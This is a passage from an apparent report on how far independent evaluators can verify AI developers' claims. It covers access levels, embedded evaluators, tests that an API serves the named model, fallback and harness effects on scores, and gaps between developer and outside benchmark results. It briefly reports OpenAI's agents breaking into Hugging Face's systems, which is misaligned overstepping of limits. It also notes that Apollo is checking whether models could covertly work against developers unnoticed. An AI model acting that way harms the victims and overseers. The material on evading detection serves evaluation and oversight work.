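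A breakdown of the datasets wouldn't be enough to check the claim about test questions. An evaluator might learn that 3% of the training text was about chemistry, but not whether it included 200 particular questions. The paper's longer list of comprehensive disclosures includes "controlled querying of datasets", which could show whether exact copies were in the training text. AL3's own list doesn't include such querying, so an evaluator who needs this check should ask for it by name.

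In the row on further training, no level of access would prove the claim, because the claim covers everything anyone might try. If attempts to refute it fail, the evaluator should report the training method, data and computing power used, so that readers can judge how serious the attempts were.

Even at AL3, an evaluator could read all of a model's internal activity on the developer's servers and still have to rely on the developer to say that customers receive the same model. A hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights would reveal any change to the file, but only if someone took it from the live servers and compared it with one recorded during the original tests. Tests from outside can expose some substitutions, as the next section explains.

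### Security, and ways to check without taking a copy

Developers have reasons to refuse some of this access. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises sharing "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It also wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. It values replication but notes that replication may require a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to provide.

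Deeper access carries risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and anyone who has studied a filter's weaknesses could leak them. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. But the "minimum necessary" access depends on the claim. If a developer wants credit for keeping test questions out of its training data, the evaluator needs some way to search that data. A company can reasonably refuse that search, in which case the claim should stay "developer-stated".

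Developers can allow many checks without handing over copies of the model or its data. Under structured access, an evaluator uses a special API to request the model's internal activity or further training, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts and audit trails limit what a careless or dishonest evaluator could do. For Model M's training data, the evaluator could submit its 200 questions to a search tool and receive only the number of matches.

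With such a search, the developer would still control what the tool searches. It could leave out a dataset by mistake, and the tool would report zero matches. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data, might one day tie a search to the data that produced a model, but they need to become more efficient for computations of this size. Secure enclaves, protected hardware in which two parties can run a computation without exposing their material to each other, are another option, but they still require all the parties to be online at the same time. For now, a remote search would justify the label "directly verified for the data the developer made searchable", with the stated assumption that those data are complete.

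### Access can leave a claim unchecked

Developers aren't the only sceptics of deeper access. A different objection is that an evaluator can have access to everything relevant and still learn little. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) summarises this objection well.

Suppose an evaluator can open all one million transcripts of a developer's internal agents, reads a random 1,000 and finds no misconduct. If a fraction r of all the transcripts contained misconduct, the chance of missing every case would be

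(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident there are at most about 3,000 bad transcripts, but there could easily be 2,000. If the report mentions only "access to all internal transcripts", readers will probably imagine a much stronger result.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran into this problem in the summer of 2026 when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described these agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues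 report. In that respect they had less access than an ordinary customer, though their access was unusually deep in others.

Weak methods also limit what access can achieve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Even with white-box access to Model M, exam questions would not provide evidence about laboratory work. The wrong scope can also limit what an evaluation achieves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

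The objection is a good reason to label evidence by what the evaluator checked rather than what they could access. If an evaluator had permission to search the training data but ran out of time, the claim about test questions is still developer-stated. The objection is a weaker argument against granting access, because the investigators at OpenAI would have learned much less from the public API.

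### What embedded evaluators have received so far

The Hugging Face incident also changed what evaluators ask for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which aren't part of the model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee who does similar work.

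Small trials had already taken place. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood then each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from July 21 to August 11, apparently separate from the Hugging Face investigation. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but were escorted and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI later told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. They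 had not verified this, so the claim most readers would care about was still developer-stated, even after an embedded review.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic has since given METR the deepest access publicly described so far, for the study of AI research discussed in the previous section. But it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. One condition in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, is that evaluators have no other significant business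 with the developer. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Its findings may still be sound, but a report that relies on them should mention the connection.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. They will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assignments differ:

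- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a second study of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

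Goodfire's work could provide the white-box test of a closed model that was missing in January, but outsiders will find it hard to judge if OpenAI keeps most of the results private.

Critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen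 the arrangements over time. Mother Jones, one of the harshest critics, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they don't have employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee who noticed something odd could ask a colleague about it, while Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone outside the approved group. Restrictions like this do the most harm when evaluators are looking for problems nobody anticipated, and matter less when they are checking a specific claim against known records.

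Apollo Research is building its assessment around four such claims, an approach it had set out in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. In 2025, METR could only assume something similar about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo will be able to examine relevant training data and records of changes to the training, although the word "relevant" leaves OpenAI room to choose what it shares.

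The publication terms also fit the labels. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. An attested statement would count as developer-stated, and an independent finding could count as directly verified. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo should print these refusals beside the claims they affect, because readers may not connect the two if the refusals appear only in an appendix.

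## Does the API serve the model that the report names?

Even with AL3 access, an evaluator who writes "Model M scored 72%" takes the name from the API and trusts that it fits. The name and the system behind it can come apart in four ways:

- The developer changes the model and keeps the name.
- A company that hosts the model for other people compresses it or swaps in a cheaper one.
- Some requests go to a different model or a faulty server, by design or by mistake.
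- The provider adds features around the model, such as a way to carry its reasoning from one request to the next, and these change what it achieves.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March 2023 version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

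Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, which was easily mistaken for a loss of mathematical capability. The study's figures support much of their argument. The June version answered "composite" to almost every question. Half the numbers were prime, so answering this way would score about 50% regardless of the model's arithmetic ability.

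The prompt asked for step-by-step working. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four, just enough for "[No]". When Chen and colleagues stopped asking for the working, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The gap between the versions shrank from 33 points to 9, so most of the fall came from the June version no longer writing out its steps. A different prompt might have made it do so again.

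For a company whose product still used the old prompt, the drop was real. An evaluator can report it accurately by writing "with this prompt, accuracy fell to 51.1%". The claim "GPT-4 can no longer identify primes" would require testing other prompts.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate dated names, so anyone who recorded the full name could tell them apart. But only the developer knows whether the filters, hidden instructions and numerical precision behind a dated name have also stayed the same.

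### Comparing the text from two endpoints

Two systems can get the same score and still write different answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares their replies. The evaluator sends the same prompts to an endpoint and to a trusted reference copy of the model, collects several replies to each prompt from both, and tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution.

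The test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For any two replies to the same prompt, the evaluator counts the positions at which they have the same character. Then

MMD = average match within the reference + average match within the endpoint − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose two reference replies match at 12% of positions on average, two endpoint replies also match at 12%, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply match at 9%. The MMD is 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.18 = 0.06. If the endpoint ran the same model, the match rate between the two sets would also be about 12%, and the MMD would be close to zero. To test whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that large, the evaluator concludes that the distributions differ.

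Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, it had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies. It was much weaker at telling full-precision weights from a 16-bit copy. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three-quarters of swaps between some models in Meta's Llama family. This weakness matters because a provider that replaces a model will often choose a close relative.

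"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which offered four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints (35%) differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. The test had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure among the 31 on average. Every Perplexity endpoint failed and every Azure endpoint passed. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the text.

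Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that they told no provider about the research before publishing it. They also released their code and data, so readers can rerun the analysis.

The 35% describes one summer and one family of models, so it is not an estimate for 2026. A failed test also does not mean that a model is worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints' text explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Evaluators should report a failed test as "this endpoint's text differs from that of the published weights" and measure any difference in score separately.

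The method requires a reference, which Meta supplied by publishing its weights, but nobody outside the developer has the weights of Model M. An evaluator can compare the developer's API in May with the same API in July, or a cloud host's endpoint with the developer's own, but neither comparison shows that the developer's API serves the checkpoint in the system card. A developer could partly address this problem with little effort by publishing a few thousand sampled replies from that checkpoint on release day. Evaluators would still have to trust the developer about where the replies came from, but the developer could not change them afterwards to match a later model.

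Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle verify whether the named model produced each answer, but a 2022 system that Gao and colleagues cite needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

### Hosts that hide a swap

A host that wants to cheat can make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses hosts that quantise a model, replace it on a random share of requests, evade benchmark tests or limit the information they disclose. Random replacement is particularly effective against a test like MMD. If a host sends a share q of requests to a cheaper model, customers receive

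(1 − q) × the named model's distribution + q × the cheaper model's distribution

If an API sends only a fraction q of requests to a different model, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measured as a squared distance, falls to q² of its value for a complete swap. At q = 16%, it is 2.56% of that value, so an evaluator would need far more replies to detect the partial swap than a complete one.

A host could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. To make this harder, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to use as few prompts as possible and to make them look like ordinary traffic. The evaluator must be able to run a reference model in full, so the test suits open models better than closed ones.

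Resellers of closed models are easier to check, because evaluators can compare their output with that of the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models unofficially. One of them sold models labeled "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" whose answers to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from those of OpenAI's API. The paper warns that passing such a comparison does not certify a reseller's model, since the test covers only the samples that the evaluator collected.

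*KBF* (2026) uses the limits of what a model knows as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions that its designers considered economically relevant, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But with only 16 comparisons, a method with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty.

An evaluator can avoid the reseller problem by buying access from the developer. If that isn't possible, the report should name the reseller and include a comparison with the official API. Both papers assume that the official API serves the correct model, so neither method can detect a developer that serves the wrong one.

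### When the developer's own servers fail

A developer can serve a model badly without intending to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
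- From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally produced wildly unlikely words, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
- In the same week, a change to how Claude picks its next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the likeliest candidate. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

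The rate of routing errors varied widely by provider. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Three evaluators using different providers could all have reported results for "Claude Sonnet 4" that week after testing services of different quality.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults. The company says this was partly because its tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A growing number of user complaints prompted the investigation. Outside evaluators would probably have missed the faults too, since they run fewer tests and can't see server logs.

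All these percentages are developer-stated, and so is Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The account of the faults deserves more trust than the assurance, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

If a report gives the exact dates of its tests, readers can later check them against the provider's incident log. Anthropic was still adding affected models to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12. An evaluator who had published a week earlier could not have known about those models, but a reader could go back and check whether the test ran on an affected day.

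### What a 16% fault does to a score

Anthropic gave no figure for how much worse the misrouted answers were, so take an invented case. A model that scores 80% gives way, on 16% of requests, to one that scores 60%. The expected score is

0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 60% = 76.8%

The 3.2-point drop could change the model's place on a leaderboard. But with 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or about 2.8 points, so an evaluator who sees 76.8% has no good reason to suspect anything.

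Suppose the evaluator did a clean run earlier and now wants to test for a fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each run needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.768 × 0.232) / 0.032² ≈ 2,600 questions

With 200 questions per run, the chance is only about 12%. If the fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, the expected fall would be 0.16 points, and each run would need nearly a million questions.

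The evaluator can improve the comparison somewhat by using the same questions in both runs, which removes differences in difficulty between question sets. Spreading a run over several days also helps, because an hour-long fault then affects only a small part of the results.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too. A fifty-step task could therefore run mostly on a faulty server. The errors would then be correlated, and an error bar that treats every step as independent would be too narrow.

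### What "max with fallback" tells a reader

Some switching between models is deliberate and disclosed, such as Claude Fable 5's fallback to an older Claude model. Leaderboards have begun to mark this with labels such as "max with fallback", where "max" is the reasoning effort and "with fallback" means that another model was available to take over refused requests. The score is then for a service that may combine two or more models.

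The label leaves out which model took over, how often and on what kind of question. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before release and recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions. It recorded 2% on GDPval-AA, its test of office-style work. Anthropic reported fallback in under 5% of sessions on average. These figures can all be correct, because Anthropic counted sessions of ordinary use and Artificial Analysis counted benchmark tasks. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models generated about 4% of the output tokens. Because that figure measures tokens rather than tasks, comparing it with the earlier 8% doesn't show that fallback halved.

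Even a low overall rate can hide a large effect on one subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two sets of scores by the testing company Vals AI:

| Fable 5 on | With fallback to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Without fallback to Opus 4.8, the overall score hardly changes, but the GPQA Diamond score falls by 37.6 points, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts questions that the filters never let Fable 5 answer. The lower score shows what a customer without fallback would get.

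The same set of results can use both rules. In the scores Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 completed the flagged cybersecurity tasks, and Opus 5 completed the flagged tasks on biology and on building frontier language models. The software company Zapier ran one of the other benchmarks without fallback, so each intervention by the filters counted as a failure. Anthropic explains both rules in footnotes, which people can easily leave out when they copy the table elsewhere.

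The label "default fallback" is less specific than a model's name, because Anthropic picks the default model on its servers according to the type of refusal. Its public list of models doesn't include these routing rules. If Anthropic changed them, the same label would refer to a different mix of models. The evaluator should therefore publish how many responses came from each model.

A listing that doesn't mention fallback is ambiguous too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels Fable 5.1 "Max Effort, Default Fallback" but Opus 5 only "Max Effort". Opus 5 also has safety filters, and Anthropic's *Fallback credit* names Opus 4.8 as the permitted fallback for Opus 5. A reader can't tell from "Max Effort" alone whether Opus 5 refused nothing, lost marks for refusals, or was replaced by Opus 4.8 on some prompts.

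The harness can also leave fallback off even when the evaluator has turned it on. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect applies the setting only on Anthropic's own API, and it prints a warning and ignores the setting on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure. A refused task then usually scores zero, just as a failed task does. Two evaluators with identical settings could therefore publish very different science scores if one used Anthropic's API and the other used Bedrock.

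### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a best score for the model of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The difference came from the harness, not from swapping or compressing the model.

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and ARC Prize can read them. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's own features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

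| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" effort and 45 at "high". Effort changes scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other.

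Many outlets soon mixed results from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that they, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score nearly thirteen times Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times Sol's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already shown that two harness features, retained reasoning and compaction, tripled its scores without a new model.

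ARC Prize uses the harnesses to answer separate questions, which seems right. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get by building on OpenAI's API with those features turned on, but it relies more on OpenAI's word. Although ARC Prize observed the 99.9% score, it can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's servers carry forward, so only OpenAI can say exactly what information the model had at each turn.

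### A minimum identity record

An evaluator can't remove all this uncertainty, but seven items would let a reader see where it lies. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for Model M | What remains developer-stated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model name | "model-m-2026-04-20", as sent in each request | That the name refers to one fixed checkpoint, the one in the system card |
| Provider | The developer's own API | The precision, hardware and hidden instructions it uses |
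| Dates | June 2–4, 2026, with a time for each request | Whether any fault affected the service on those days |
| Settings | Temperature 1, up to 16,000 tokens per answer, fallback off | That the servers applied the settings as documented |
| Harness | Inspect, with its version and the test code; no provider memory features | Nothing here; with such features on, what they kept or removed |
| Returned version data | "model-m-2026-04-20" in all 200 responses | That the returned name is true and complete |
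| Repeat checks | 25 fixed prompts, 10 replies each, before and after the test; no difference found | That the endpoint served the right model to begin with |

The middle column comes from the evaluator's records and from responses it observed. The evaluator should also record the benchmark version. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 66 on September 1, 2026 and at 53 in a later comparison, while Opus 5 went from 63 to 51. The company had revised its index in between, so a reader who saw only the scores might have thought that both models had deteriorated.

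Evaluators are more likely to skip repeat checks than any other item, but these checks needn't cost much. Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar per audit in 2024 for short replies from Llama models, though auditing a model that reasons at length would cost more. Checks before and after a test can reveal a lasting change, but they can miss a fault that lasts only a few hours, so a long test needs a few more checks in the middle. They also can't reveal that an endpoint served the wrong model throughout, because both sets of replies would match.

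Even a complete record doesn't justify labelling the model's identity "directly verified". The evaluator can instead write: "The endpoint that the developer calls model-m-2026-04-20 scored 72% on June 2–4, 2026. The developer states that this is the checkpoint in its system card."

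## How far do developers' own scores agree with independent ones?

Even if an endpoint serves the checkpoint described in the system card, the developer's published score for it could be too high, and there is usually no independent score to check it against. Reuel and colleagues found only one reporting party for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in Evaluation Cards. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, when it based a conclusion about risk largely on scores that OpenAI had supplied. If the label "developer-stated" is a reason for caution, readers need to know how much to discount the score.

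Two projects have compared developers' scores with outsiders' scores across several companies. One found an average gap of about one percentage point, and the other found five.

### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model that it had tested itself and set its own result against the published one:

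| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. Epoch divided each gap by the standard error of its own score, found none statistically significant, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

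Epoch's eight non-significant results are limited evidence of agreement. Its standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated its score by four points or more without the gap being statistically significant. Pooling the seven gaps is more informative. If the published scores are treated as exact and Epoch's errors as independent, the average gap has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +3 points, which rules out large exaggeration on average on this benchmark. But Epoch looked at only one model per company, and a developer has few ways to raise a score on a multiple-choice test. One way is to take the majority vote of many answers, and Epoch found no sign of it.

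### When a five-point gap is noise

Evaluation Cards seems to show weaker agreement. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, Reuel and colleagues found scores more than 5% apart in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The 5% threshold ignores sampling variation, so some of the 94 gaps will be due to chance.

If a model's true accuracy on a 198-question test is 85%, its score on one run has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so their scores will differ by more than five points about one time in six by chance alone.

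This calculation assumes that each evaluator drew its own 198 questions. On GPQA Diamond, everyone uses the same ones. If the set happens to be unusually hard, both scores fall together and the gap between them stays the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correction:

variance of the gap = variance of score A + variance of score B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is the variation that the two scores share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a simple model of question difficulty fits many benchmarks. Under that model, half the variance of a single run comes from the choice of questions and half from chance in the answers. Two runs on the same questions share the first half, so the standard error of the gap falls from 3.6 points to 2.5. Chance then produces a gap of more than five points about one time in 20. If both evaluators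 also average eight runs, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and a five-point gap almost certainly has a cause other than chance.

By the same reasoning, Epoch's test was too lenient. Its standard errors include random variation from the choice of questions, which cancels out when the developer used the same 198 questions. A test without that component could have detected smaller gaps between the two scores.

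Chance probably doesn't explain most of the 94 disagreements. If chance made one in six comparisons disagree, it would account for about 30 of them, and if it made one in 20 disagree, about nine. The true rate depends on the size of each benchmark, and some are tiny. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which changing only the random seed moved scores on small mathematics tests by 5 to 15 points.

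The 94 groups also do not show that developers exaggerate, because the count includes gaps in both directions and two organisations that disagree may both be outsiders. The rate also depends on the denominator. Of all the pairs with more than one reporting party (about 900), only 7.2% crossed the threshold.

### A larger estimate

The five-point figure comes from *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue, a fellow in the AI safety research programme SPAR. He compared 194 developer scores with outsiders' scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

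The interval covers sampling error but not mistakes in the matching. Donahue used a language model to decide which names referred to the same model or test, and SPAR's *How We Built This* mentions an audit that found 27 methodological problems. One was a bias towards choosing reasoning variants of models for comparison. If Donahue paired a developer's score at high reasoning effort with an outsider's at low effort, the difference would count as exaggeration. The page also presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

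Still, both estimates can be roughly right, because Donahue's data cover 15 benchmarks, and the settings matter more on many tests than on GPQA.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a model called o3 and announced its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems. With o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", OpenAI could "get over 25%", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch published its own test results on April 18, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. In Epoch's test, o3 scored about 10%.

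Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power or different problems. OpenAI's December result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap unless Epoch dropped many of the earlier problems from the later set, beyond the ten it had taken out to make public. The December system solved more than 25% of the 180 problems in the earlier set, or more than 45, while the released o3 solved 10% of the 290 in the later set, or 29.

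OpenAI said the product had changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. ARC Prize could partly check this because it had tested both the preview and the released model on its own puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% with low computing power and 88% with high, while the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not get as much computing power as the preview had used.

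An independent organisation had verified the December ARC score of 88%, but readers who expected the same score from the product were still disappointed. The verification applied to the system that was tested, and it could not establish that OpenAI would sell that system.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, or 30% of the full set if the missing answers count as failures. A developer could have published the 82% with a footnote without saying anything false, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. The answered tasks also tended to be easier, so 82% probably overstates what the model could do.

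Epoch is also not fully independent of OpenAI on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch admitted that it had not communicated this clearly enough, including to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The Decoder reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch measured o3's 10% score itself, but we have only OpenAI's word that the problems were new to o3.

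### Llama 4 on LM Arena

On LM Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", in a passage that thezvi reproduced. That rating put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

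Meta entered a different version of Maverick in LM Arena from the one people could download. Its fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. LM Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, changed its own rules, and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the Arena version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta’s Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LM Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

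Meta said that it experiments with many variants and had tuned this one for chat, but denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

Maverick also appears in Epoch's GPQA comparison, where Meta's published score was within 2.8 points of Epoch's. A company can evidently publish one score that independent testing roughly matches and another that misleads, both under the same product name. A single reliability rating for Meta would have been wrong for one of these scores.

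### A true score can still mislead

A published score is false if the named system did not achieve it under the conditions the developer described. Nobody has shown that o3's 25% or Maverick's 1417 is false. Maverick's Arena rating came from real votes for a model that Meta had labelled experimental. OpenAI's figure for o3 is still developer-stated, because no outsider can rerun the December system. LeCun's "fudged" could mean that Meta altered numbers or that it picked a flattering version for each test, and only altering numbers would make a score false.

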